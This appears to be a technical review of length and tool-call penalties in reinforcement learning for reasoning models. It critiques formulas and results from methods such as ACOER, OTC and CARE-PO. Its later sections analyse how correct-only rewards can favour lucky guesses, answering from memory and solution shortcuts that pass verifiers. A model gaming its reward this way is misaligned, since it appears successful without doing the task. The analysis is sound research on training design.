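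### How ACOER works

ACOER gives a wrong answer no length term. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + α·g(ℓ/B), with g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

Both B and α change during training:

- B is a token budget, set at 85% of a running average of correct-answer lengths and never below 512.
- α is the weight of the length term. It starts at 0.02 and, after 200 steps, grows by 2% per update while accuracy holds. If average accuracy is at least 2 points lower than it was 100 steps earlier, α shrinks by 5% instead. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.50.

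Suppose correct answers have averaged 4,000 tokens, so the budget is 3,400. A correct answer of 1,700 tokens has g = 0.70, one of 3,400 has g = 0, and one of 3,740 has g = −0.39. At 4,080 tokens the formula takes the logarithm of zero, and beyond that the logarithm of a negative number. The reward is therefore undefined for every correct answer at least 2% longer than the running average, probably a large share of them. The training code must assign these answers some value, which determines how ACOER treats long correct answers, but the paper does not specify it.

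The team uses a moving budget because, it argues, a fixed limit rewards small cuts more and more as responses get shorter. With a fixed limit, however, the linear formula gives the same reward, 0.0037, for saving 100 tokens at any length. The moving budget does increase the reward for small cuts, because when B halves, each token saved earns twice as much at the same fraction of the budget.

The rule for α can also miss a slow decline in accuracy. Accuracy could fall by 1.9 points every 100 steps, losing 19 points over 1,000 steps, while α kept growing. Short-RL avoids this by comparing accuracy with the best so far. If the trainer updates α at every step, as the formula indicates, α can rise from 0.02 to its ceiling of 0.50 in about 160 steps. Lowering α again has little effect in groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

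ACOER's stability is hard to attribute to these parts, though this doesn't show that ACOER fails. The published tables do not include results for ACOER with one part removed, and its results come from a single run. That run could have been stable by luck, since one of the two plain correct-only runs also stayed above the team's threshold for collapse without any of the adaptive parts.

ACOER's results by difficulty are:

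| MATH-500 level | Before training | ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7%, 2,814 tokens | 97.7%, 603 tokens |
| 2 | 95.6%, 3,266 | 96.7%, 845 |
| 3 | 91.4%, 4,374 | 92.4%, 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8%, 6,062 | 90.6%, 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4%, 8,404 | 74.6%, 3,986 |

The loss at level 5 is five problems out of 134, with one answer per problem. It could mean that the reward cut reasoning that hard problems need, but accuracy did not fall on three other benchmarks. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 hard competition problems, it rose from 76.4% to 78.1% while tokens fell by 56%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, which is two more problems out of 30, and on OlympiadBench it stayed at 55.3%. These results do not show that ACOER made the model worse at hard mathematics.

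### The case against length terms on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues argue that a length penalty on wrong answers does damage in two ways. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty makes longer wrong answers score slightly worse. The effect on each update is small but always in the same direction, so over thousands of steps the model learns to cut its reasoning short. In groups where every answer is wrong, GRPO magnifies differences in length, so the penalty occasionally has a much larger effect.

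As evidence, the team reports that all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, while only one of the six with correct-only or threshold penalties did. These counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They add up to 14 methods, but the paper reports 11 training configurations and prints nine reward formulas, none of which is a threshold penalty.

The steady pressure is also very weak at the smallest penalty weight, 0.01. In a typical mixed group, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, it changes a wrong answer's advantage by at most 0.022 over the entire token limit, while the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by about 2.2. The length term on correct answers, which the correct-only runs also have, is 30 times as strong as the one on wrong answers.

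All-wrong groups could still matter, because the size of the weight cancels out in them. But they make up only about 3% of groups on problems with a 20% pass rate, and almost none at 70%. All-correct groups are much more common when a model is good at its training problems, making up 44% of groups at a 95% pass rate. In those groups, GRPO magnifies length differences among correct answers in the same way. The team acknowledges this as a second way training can collapse and uses it to explain the failed correct-only seed. It would also explain every other collapsed run, since all of them rewarded shorter correct answers.

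### Most of the runs reward longer wrong answers

The derivation assumes that a wrong answer gets a reward of −βℓ, which falls as the answer gets longer. But the printed formula for the weighted runs is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which gives longer wrong answers a higher reward. The table applies the printed formulas to two wrong answers.

| Reward | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 8,000 tokens | A longer wrong answer earns |
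|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | −0.037 | −0.293 | less |
| Wrong-answer weight 0.01 | −0.0088 | −0.0002 | more |
| Wrong-answer weight 0.10 | −0.088 | −0.002 | more |
| ReCut | −0.001 | −0.000125 | more |
| GRPO-LEAD, altered | −1 | −1 | the same |
| Correct-only and ACOER | 0 | 0 | the same |

Of all the printed rewards, only the uniform penalty charges wrong answers for length.

The formula could be a misprint, with the code doing what the derivation assumes. The order of the collapses is slight evidence against this. The paper marks the onset at step 600 for a weight of 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10. Larger weights should delay the collapse like this if the term rewarded long wrong answers, whereas penalising them should speed it up or make no difference. The paper attributes the timing to early fluctuations, which is possible with one run per weight.

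However, the printed formula should have made wrong answers longer, and the team reports that the collapsed methods shortened right and wrong answers alike. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) deliberately rewards wrong answers for length, and its wrong answers did get longer during training while its correct ones got shorter. In the team's runs, a weight of 0.10 or less may have been too small to offset the pressure to shorten that came from correct answers. Until the team establishes which formula it used, the weighted runs cannot show that penalising long wrong answers causes collapse.

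The GRPO-LEAD run is a clearer counterexample. Every wrong answer received −1 regardless of length, yet accuracy fell to 55.8%, the lowest final score in the comparison. The reward put unusually strong pressure on correct answers to be short. For example, an attempt that uses 5% of the length limit gets a higher average reward than one that uses 85% if it is at least 73% as likely to be correct. Under the linear correct-only reward, it must be at least 81% as likely.

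ReCut put even more pressure on correct answers to be short. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 70% of the time with 1,000. The short attempt then gets almost twice the average reward, despite failing six times as often. ReCut's reward penalises a long wrong answer less than a short one, so penalising long failures cannot have caused ReCut's collapse.

This leaves the uniform penalty as the only real test, and its run is quite directly comparable with the correct-only runs. Both rewards deduct 0.3 from a correct answer that uses the full limit. They differ in that the uniform reward also penalises wrong answers for length, while the correct-only reward adds a constant 0.3 to every correct answer. The uniform run's final accuracy was 68.0%, between the 84.4% and 59.6% of the two correct-only seeds, and its length at step 400 was also between theirs. The difference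 between two seeds with the same reward is therefore larger than any effect attributable to penalising wrong answers.

Even the better correct-only seed lost accuracy on MATH-500 over the last 200 steps, falling from 87.8% to 84.4%. On OlympiadBench it scored 33.2%, compared with 55.3% before training and 32.5% for the uniform penalty. On AIME 2025 it solved three problems, down from nine. A longer run might well have ended with both seeds below the team's threshold.

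### Why the advantages cannot explode

The advantages of two wrong answers are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9, so advantages cannot diverge as the team claims. The proof wrongly lets the standard deviation of the two lengths shrink to zero while holding the gap between them fixed. With two answers, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so both shrink together.

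An advantage of 3.9 can also occur without a length penalty, when one answer is correct and 15 are wrong. GRPO does magnify trivial differences in length, but that claim does not depend on divergence.

A threshold penalty can affect length under GRPO, because GRPO compares the rewards of sampled answers, and answers on either side of the threshold get different rewards. If all 16 sampled answers are wrong and only one exceeds the threshold, that answer's advantage is −3.9, the most extreme value possible. The team also argues that threshold penalties are safe because a step function is flat almost everywhere and so has no gradient with respect to length, but GRPO never uses that gradient.

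An experiment by Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, shows a threshold penalty causing collapse. Their reward gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer found so far for that problem. A longer correct answer gets a reduced reward, which they varied on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
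|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0%, 4,636 tokens | 27.9%, 12,019 tokens |
| 0.7 | 84.8%, 2,343 | 35.8%, 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2%, 1,417 | 28.8%, 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4%, 651 | 16.9%, 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6%, 314 | 7.9%, 1,510 |

Accuracy falls as the penalty on long correct answers gets harsher. None of these runs applies a length term to wrong answers, and the penalty on correct ones is a pure step function of length. The usual cancellation cannot be the cause of the drop in accuracy, because the update divides by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation. At the harshest setting, a long solution gets no reward however reliable it is, so the model can do better by trying something very short.

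Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their multiplicative penalty on correct answers only. High weights shortened responses but removed much of the gain in accuracy, while weights below 0.33 mostly made responses longer.

Short wrong answers are not necessarily a sign of damage either. After training with *DLER*'s token cap and changes to the optimiser, the average number of reasoning steps in a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on AIME 2024 fell from 736 to 131, while its accuracy was unchanged.

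Lee and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion. A uniform penalty with a weight of 0.3 can ruin a small model within 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO, but a correct-only penalty with the same weight can ruin it too. The earlier hard-problem example is still a reason to exempt wrong answers from the penalty, because it does not depend on this experiment. To measure how much the wrong answers contribute, a trainer would need runs that apply a length term only to wrong answers, penalising length in some and rewarding it in others, with several seeds for each.

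### Rewarding brevity in all answers or only correct ones

Han and colleagues had made a more direct comparison in September 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with a length reward for correct answers only and once with the same reward for all answers. The table also includes their run without a length reward. The averages cover five mathematics tests.

| Who receives the length reward | Average | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
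|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9%, 4,765 tokens | 79.6%, 3,617 tokens | 28.7%, 11,046 tokens |
| Correct answers only | 63.3%, 2,710 | 83.2%, 2,072 | 32.0%, 6,641 |
| All answers | 60.2%, 4,658 | 82.4%, 3,823 | 29.7%, 9,711 |
| No answers | 62.4%, 3,974 | 84.0%, 2,997 | 29.3%, 9,822 |

(The published token averages are lower than the plain means of the five tests, but the order is the same either way.)

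Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers. Strangely, rewarding it in all answers left responses nearly as long as before training, and longer than after training with no length reward, rather than causing collapse.

Collapse would have been easy to predict from the reward. In the correct-only version, the shortest correct answer gets 1.19 for length and the longest gets 0.05, while correctness adds 0.9. If the same scale applies to all answers, a very short wrong answer gets a total of 1.19 and the longest correct one gets 0.95. Each group also contained many short answers, because Han and colleagues cut off the reasoning early in nine of every 12 responses and made the model answer.

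The optimiser may be one reason for the different outcome. Han and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Those are the groups in which GRPO would most magnify the effect of length.

The paper's explanation is that rewarding all answers weakened the pressure to shorten correct ones. This does not fully account for the result, because weaker pressure should bring the length closer to the 3,974 tokens of the run with no length reward, but not above it.

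The rest of the table suggests that the method is sensitive to small changes in the reward weights. With the length reward limited to correct answers, raising the correctness weight from 0.9 to 1.5 lengthened responses from 2,710 to 4,547 tokens. A run with a length weight of 1.5 and a correctness weight of 1.0 averaged 4,482 tokens, even though it favoured brevity more strongly. These differences are nearly as large as the one between rewarding only correct answers for length and rewarding all answers. That comparison supports the correct-only version, but it would take repeated runs to show how much of the difference comes from excluding wrong answers.

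### Tests on larger models

The nearest test at a larger scale is *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, puzzles and other tasks, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The length penalty starts at 14,000 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at the limit. One version applies the full penalty to every answer. The other multiplies the penalty by the group's pass rate when the answer is correct. On a problem with a 25% pass rate, this second version deducts 0.125 for a correct answer of 15,000 tokens and 0.5 for a wrong answer of the same length.

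| | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens |
| Same penalty for every answer | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
| Weaker penalty for correct answers to hard problems | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

Both versions apply a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, and neither collapsed. This contradicts the claim that any such penalty causes collapse, although the penalty here is much gentler than a uniform one. A wrong answer gains nothing by being shorter than 14,000 tokens, so there is no reward for an immediate guess. The team also selected the model from step 250, before any of Lee and colleagues' collapses began, though step counts are only loosely comparable across such different set-ups.

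Both versions treat wrong answers the same, so the difference between them comes from how they treat correct ones. Relaxing the penalty on correct answers to hard problems raised accuracy on all three tests. On the six AIME problems that the first version solved less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. Some of that rise is expected by chance, because the team picked those problems for the first version's low scores.

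Other reports on larger models do not settle whether to penalise the length of wrong answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) does not penalise it, on the grounds that an answer can fail for many reasons and a penalty may suppress useful exploration. Its method gives shorter correct answers more weight once the pass rate is high enough, and keeps every correct answer's advantage positive. On a 35-billion-parameter model, this produced much shorter outputs, with a reward curve similar to that of training without it. No comparison run penalised the length of wrong answers. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports that, with a 10-billion-parameter model, a length reward began to count against long correct answers once a group's pass rate exceeded two thirds.

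## Penalising tool calls and other computation only on success

Many models now work as agents, calling outside tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter while they solve a problem. Each call takes time and often money, so trainers penalise calls much as they penalise tokens. As with tokens, they must decide whether to apply the penalty when the answer is wrong.

### OTC's multiplier

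Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC). It multiplies the correctness reward r by a score for using few calls:

R = r · sin(πm / (m + n))

Here m is the number of calls in the rollout and n is the target. The target is the fewest calls the model has needed so far for a correct answer to that question. If the model has ever succeeded without a call, the target is zero and the score becomes cos(πm / (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of six, the rewards are:

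| Rollout | Target of two calls | Target of zero calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, two calls | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Correct, six calls | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, two calls | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, six calls | 0 | 0 |

PPO draws only one rollout per question, so the PPO version of OTC always uses the zero-target formula.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the efficiency score to the correctness reward. Training became unstable, and the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without finding the answer. Multiplying the two avoids this as long as wrong answers earn exactly zero, but a format reward gives them some credit. With a format reward of 0.2 and a target of two calls, a wrong answer earns 0.20 with two calls and 0.14 with six. Wang and colleagues accept this because failed calls cost money too, but when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation would scale this small difference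 up to a full-sized training signal.

They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions with a search engine, and 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models to solve mathematics problems with Python. The table compares OTC with GRPO trained on correctness alone. Most questions in Natural Questions require one fact, while those in HotpotQA require several.

| Model and test | Correctness only | OTC |
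|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.4%, 1.4 calls | 44.4%, 1.0 calls |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 31.2%, 1.8 | 36.5%, 1.4 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 39.9%, 1.7 | 44.4%, 1.0 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 34.1%, 2.1 | 36.6%, 1.0 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 2.2 | 20.0%, 1.1 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 2.3 | 20.0%, 1.1 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 2.1 | 36.7%, 0.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 2.1 | 23.3%, 0.8 |

Each drop in accuracy on AIME amounts to a single problem. The largest saving came with PPO, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model's searches on Natural Questions from 3.3 to 1.0 and left accuracy almost unchanged. PPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 35.5%.

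OTC may have improved accuracy on the search tasks by making training more stable, since it delayed a collapse that tends to occur with GRPO in this setting. Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to tell the model to search only when it lacked knowledge, so the reward may not explain all of the reduction in tool calls.

### Answering from memory

A model that skips a search has to answer from memory. Suppose the target is zero calls and the maximum is four, as in the search experiments. A correct answer with one search earns 0.87, so answering from memory earns more on average if it is more than 87% as likely to be right. If searching gives 60% accuracy, answering from memory earns more when its accuracy is above about 52%, so the model can lose up to eight points of accuracy on such questions.

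A lucky guess can also set the target too low. If the model guesses right 5% of the time, 45 attempts without a search have a 90% chance of including a correct answer, after which every search lowers the reward for a correct answer. The target can instead be too high. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, object that taking the minimum from the model's own rollouts lets redundant calls persist, because if every correct rollout makes the same unnecessary calls, none of them is penalised.

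On a question that the model can rarely answer from memory, OTC should still favour searching. If the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 60% chance after one search, the average rewards are 0.05 and 0.52. But when *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated OTC training on newer models, the 27-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling tools after step 300, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout. In a longer run, its success rate in training also fell.

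This state is hard to leave because once no rollout in a group makes a call, the model gets no evidence from that group that searching would have helped. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse, but they also trained at a lower learning rate, so size may not be the reason. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8.

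CARE-PO sets the target before training instead. For each task, a judge model reduces a known successful rollout to its essential steps. Their number becomes the budget, and the judge also lists the evidence they need. The cost of a rollout is

u = calls / budget + share of the evidence it never found

with exact repeats counted twice. A correct answer earns 1 + 0.5·tanh(γ(1 − u)), where γ sets how sharply the reward falls with cost. With a budget of four and γ = 1, a correct answer with all the evidence earns 1.23 after two calls and 0.77 after six. A correct answer from memory, with no calls and no evidence, earns 1.00. Under OTC it would earn the maximum.

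CARE-PO gives wrong answers partial credit for evidence and scales that credit by the same cost factor, so it is not a correct-only penalty. The credit is small enough that no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. The trainer also adds the known successful rollout to every group so that each group contains an example of useful searching.

At the lower of two effort settings, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks, rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, while its tool calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2. Accuracy sometimes fell under the fixed budget, however. At the same setting, the 9-billion-parameter model dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% on 2Wiki, which needs facts from several pages.

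Other designs change which searches count:

- *Search-G1* (2026) makes the first search free and applies one flat charge to correct answers that search more than once. It also checks whether the model could have answered without searching, and gives a search more credit when it could not.
- *SAAS* (2026) charges only fully correct answers. When it targets redundant searches, it charges for those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout.
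- *AutoSearch* (2026) makes the model answer after every retrieval step and takes the first step with a correct answer as the depth it needed.

The last two can still mistake a lucky answer for evidence that further searching was unnecessary.

A trainer can also reward searching directly. *SE-Search* (2026) subtracts a point per query after the first when the answer is correct and adds a point per query, up to a maximum, when it is wrong. A useless extra query therefore raises the average reward whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right. This is the same problem as padding under the cosine reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead gives a bonus for up to 30 calls, but only if the answer earns some credit, so extra calls can still raise the reward of a successful rollout.

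### Calls on easy problems

Fang and Sun penalise calls only in correct answers to problems with a pass rate above 20%. They call these problems simple, although the model may fail most attempts at them. They also limit how far the call penalty can lower a correct answer's advantage, because GRPO would otherwise magnify small differences in the number of calls when every answer in a group is correct.

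On GSM8K, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's Python calls from 0.83 per problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell less, from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training without the limit on advantages broke down near step 1,100. That model scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 with 0.27 tool calls, compared with 26.7% and 0.70 calls with the limit. The scores differ by two problems, so the breakdown is better evidence for the limit than this difference is.

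*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help. As with Toggle, a pass-rate threshold reduces this risk.

### Reasoning in hidden steps

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal state from one step into the next instead of writing a word. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) added a small component that decides after each step whether to continue, then used GRPO to shorten the reasoning.

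Their length term adapts the one in Kimi k1.5 but applies only to correct answers:

length term = −λ(ℓ − mean) / (longest − shortest)

The mean, longest and shortest lengths all come from the group's correct answers. If the pass rate is below a cutoff, the sign flips and longer correct answers earn more. The cutoff was 100%, so shorter answers earned more only when every rollout in the group was correct. The weight λ was 0.0001 for the penalty and 0.1 for the reward.

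The length terms in a group add up to zero, so only more correct answers can raise the group's total reward. Ning and colleagues hoped this would stop the model from trading accuracy for brevity. But GRPO compares rollouts within the group, where the shorter ones still score higher, and the penalty by itself could reduce accuracy, so they added the reward for longer reasoning.

The two weights are misleading. Take four correct answers of 2, 4, 4 and 6 steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the tiny weight, so the shortest gets an advantage of +1.41 and the longest −1.41. If one of the four-step answers is wrong, the sign flips, but the shortest still gets +0.46 and the longest +0.69. The pressure to shorten is about twelve times as strong as the pressure to lengthen, despite a weight a thousand times smaller. (The small constant in GRPO's divisor could lower this ratio.)

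Ning and colleagues trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an enlarged GSM8K dataset. One had learned to use six hidden steps on every problem, and the other used more steps on problems with longer solutions.

| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 49.7%, 6.0 steps | 50.1%, 1.8 steps |
| Steps vary with the problem | 51.4%, 8.3 | 48.1%, 1.9 |

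The first version kept its accuracy with 71% fewer steps, while the second lost 3.3 points. Despite the reward for longer reasoning, neither version ever reasoned for longer than its maximum before reinforcement learning. A model trained to reason in words scored 57.1% with about 29 tokens, and one trained to answer immediately scored 26.5%.

### Calls with different prices

Tool calls can differ in how much compute they require, whereas hidden steps in the same model each require about the same amount. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a long tool response increases the compute needed for every later step, because the model has to process a longer context. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, OTC cut a 9-billion-parameter model's calls by 39% and the total context it processed by 49%, so counting only calls understated the saving in compute.

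*xRouter* (2025) charges money instead. It trains a model that either answers a request itself or passes it to other models, with the reward

R = success × (K − λC)

where K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the models called and success is 1 or 0. Suppose K is 1 and λ is 0.5. A cheap model with a cost of 0.1 succeeds half the time, and an expensive one with a cost of 0.8 succeeds 75% of the time. The average rewards are 0.475 and 0.45, so training favours the cheap model even though it fails twice as often. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much a failure costs the user.

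*Uno-Orchestra* (2026) also penalises successful rollouts for their cost relative to recent rollouts. A failed rollout can earn at most 0.10, so the model cannot collect a large reward for low-cost wrong answers. In *ToolCUA* (2026), an agent that operates a computer earns rewards for suitable tool use and short action sequences only if it completes the task.

Like correct-only length penalties, these rules do not penalise computation used in failed attempts. On GAIA, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues tested made an average of 8.3 tool calls per question. Of these, 3.1 were in rollouts that reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those rollouts gave wrong answers. CARE-PO, which does penalise failures, achieved more than half of its saving at its lower effort setting by reducing calls in such rollouts.

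### When a charge moves work elsewhere

Tool calls and written reasoning can substitute for each other. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that access to Python sometimes reduced total tokens on mathematics, probably because short programs replaced written calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports the same for a 30-billion-parameter model, though 4-billion-parameter models used up to 35% more tokens with tools. Penalising tool calls could therefore lead a model to write out its calculations again, while penalising tokens could lead it to do more of the work with tools.

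Fang and Sun's results are consistent with such a shift. Their model nearly stopped using Python on GSM8K without losing accuracy, so it must have done the necessary calculations itself. With tools disabled, it also scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The shift may have been useful here, but the number of calls alone does not show whether the shift saved computation.

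*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises both tool calls and tokens to prevent a web-search agent from replacing calls with text. The reward is the product of correctness, a call score and a token score. Each score compares the rollout's usage with the lowest usage among correct rollouts. A correct answer that uses six calls when the fewest was two gets a call score of 0.24, compared with 0.71 under OTC.

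Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the correctness condition. On GAIA, this version made 0.07 tool calls per question and scored 13.6%, while the model trained with the full method made 20.1 calls and scored 69.9%. They describe the version's responses as immediate and empty, but it still wrote 4,239 tokens per question. Before this stage of training, the model had written 7,299 tokens and made 24.5 calls per question. Calls almost disappeared while text fell by only 42%, which suggests the model wrote at length where it would previously have searched.

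When tool calls are penalised only on correct answers, the evidence that models replace them with text is weaker, and total text fell in both of the following cases. Reinforcement learning cut another model's calls on GAIA from 21.8 to 10.6 and its tokens from 6,412 to 4,915. Text per call rose by more than half, either because some work moved into text or because the calls that disappeared had involved little writing. In the OTC test by Ye and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote 26% fewer tokens on GAIA, and text per turn rose by only about 12%.

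Reasoning longer before each tool call can also be worth the extra computation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer made fewer calls than agents that reasoned briefly, and that their calls succeeded more often, over 70% of the time. These were different agents, so the comparison does not show that penalising calls would make an agent that reasons briefly behave like one that reasons longer.

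A trainer who measures only one resource can miss changes in others. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) raised models' reasoning effort on two tests. On τ²-bench, output tokens grew but the number of turns hardly changed, so a penalty on turns would have missed most of the extra computation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the agents also took more turns.

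## Correct guesses and shortcuts that still earn the reward for brevity

A correct-only penalty applies whenever the answer is right, however the model reached it. A lucky guess, a remembered formula and a full solution all pass the same check, and the shortest gets the highest reward. Exempting wrong answers protects reasoning on hard problems because guesses rarely succeed there, but it gives much less protection on problems where short attempts often succeed.

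### A question the model can often guess

Take a question that a quick guess answers correctly 60% of the time and long reasoning 75% of the time. As in the hard-problem example, the guess uses 5% of the token limit and long reasoning uses 85%. With a weight of 0.3, the average correct-only rewards are:

- guess: 0.60 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.591
- long reasoning: 0.75 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.559

Training therefore favours the guess. Halving the weight to 0.15 reverses the choice, with 0.596 for the guess and 0.654 for long reasoning.

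Thinking adds 15 percentage points of accuracy on the guessable question, the same gain as on the hard problem, where it earned three times as much reward as guessing. But a long attempt loses 0.255 only when it succeeds. Long attempts at the hard problem succeed one time in five, so the penalty lowers their average reward by 0.051. On the guessable question they succeed three times in four, so the penalty lowers it by 0.191, which is more than the reward gained from the extra accuracy.

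The next table gives the highest weight at which long reasoning still earns more than guessing.

| | Uniform penalty | Correct-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem (5% against 20%) | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Guessable question (60% against 75%) | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Exempting wrong answers raises the safe weight almost fivefold on the hard problem but only by about a third on the guessable question.

Requiring a high pass rate before penalizing length may not prevent this problem either, because a pass rate measures how easy a question is only if the model's correct answers come from solving it. With a threshold of 50%, Toggle would apply its token budget to this question even if every correct answer were a guess.

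The arithmetic shows which choice earns more reward, but it can't predict what a particular training run will do. The clearest observation under a correct-only penalty comes from tool use. In the OTC runs by Ye and colleagues, one model almost stopped searching and answered from memory. Zhang and Zuo suspected guessing in written reasoning, but a small loss of reliability would have looked the same. The other evidence, from models trained or tested under different rewards, shows that shortcuts exist and pass verifiers. The claim that a correct-only penalty would make them more common is an inference from the formula.

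### Removing guessable questions

The most direct defence is to keep easily guessed questions out of training. *Kimi k1.5* excluded all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions to avoid rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. For other general questions, it asked a model to guess the answer without any chain of thought, and dropped the question if the model got it right within eight attempts. The paper reports that eight attempts removed most of the easily exploited questions.

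If each guess is right with probability g, independently of the others, the filter removes the question with probability 1 − (1 − g)⁸:

| Chance that one guess is right | Chance that the filter removes the question |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 60% | 99.9% |

The filter would almost certainly remove the guessable question above. It would keep about two thirds of questions like the hard problem, but a correct-only penalty already favours reasoning on those at any ordinary weight.

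However, the filter also removes questions that the model can legitimately answer briefly, because it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. A model that can do a simple calculation without writing it down will pass the eight-guess test, and the trainer then loses a question for which a short answer is appropriate. The Kimi team may not have minded this loss, since it also used pass rates over ten attempts to screen out trivial questions.

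Excluding whole formats has greater drawbacks, because many examinations in medicine, law and science consist of multiple-choice questions, and in a proof the reasoning is the answer. *Kimi k1.5* also lists coverage of many disciplines as a goal for its training questions, which the exclusions make harder to achieve. A trainer could keep some multiple-choice questions by deleting the options and asking for the answer itself, if a verifier can check it. Brevity can also carry over to formats that the trainer left out, as it did to other subjects under Toggle.

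Brevity learned on short tasks can also carry over to harder ones and reduce accuracy. Vollmer rewarded brevity on a training mix in which 75.3% of the prompts were function calls, formatting instructions and similar tasks that a model can solve with a checklist of 150 to 400 tokens. The rest were mathematics, with no science. After 198 steps, the model followed instructions much better, but its responses on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were 5.2 times shorter. Its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 60% to 40% on AIME.

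Vollmer's result is not direct evidence about guessing, because the short answers it rewarded were legitimate and the run also tightened its limit on response length. But if a habit learned on function calls can spread to physics, a habit of guessing might spread too. Removing guessable questions could then protect reasoning on the questions that remain.

### Shortcuts within a solution

The Kimi filter tests only for guesses made without any reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied shortcuts that models take partway through a written solution. They count a correct solution as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

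- The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem tests.
- It bypasses the relevant skill instead of exercising it in another valid way.
- The working shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is right.

In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it matched, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

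To identify shortcuts, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with doctorates label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one expert per solution. They used some of these labels to refine a panel of three language models, which then judged a much larger set by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It found 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

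The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These shares include wrong answers, which earn nothing under a correct-only reward. Among correct answers to the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

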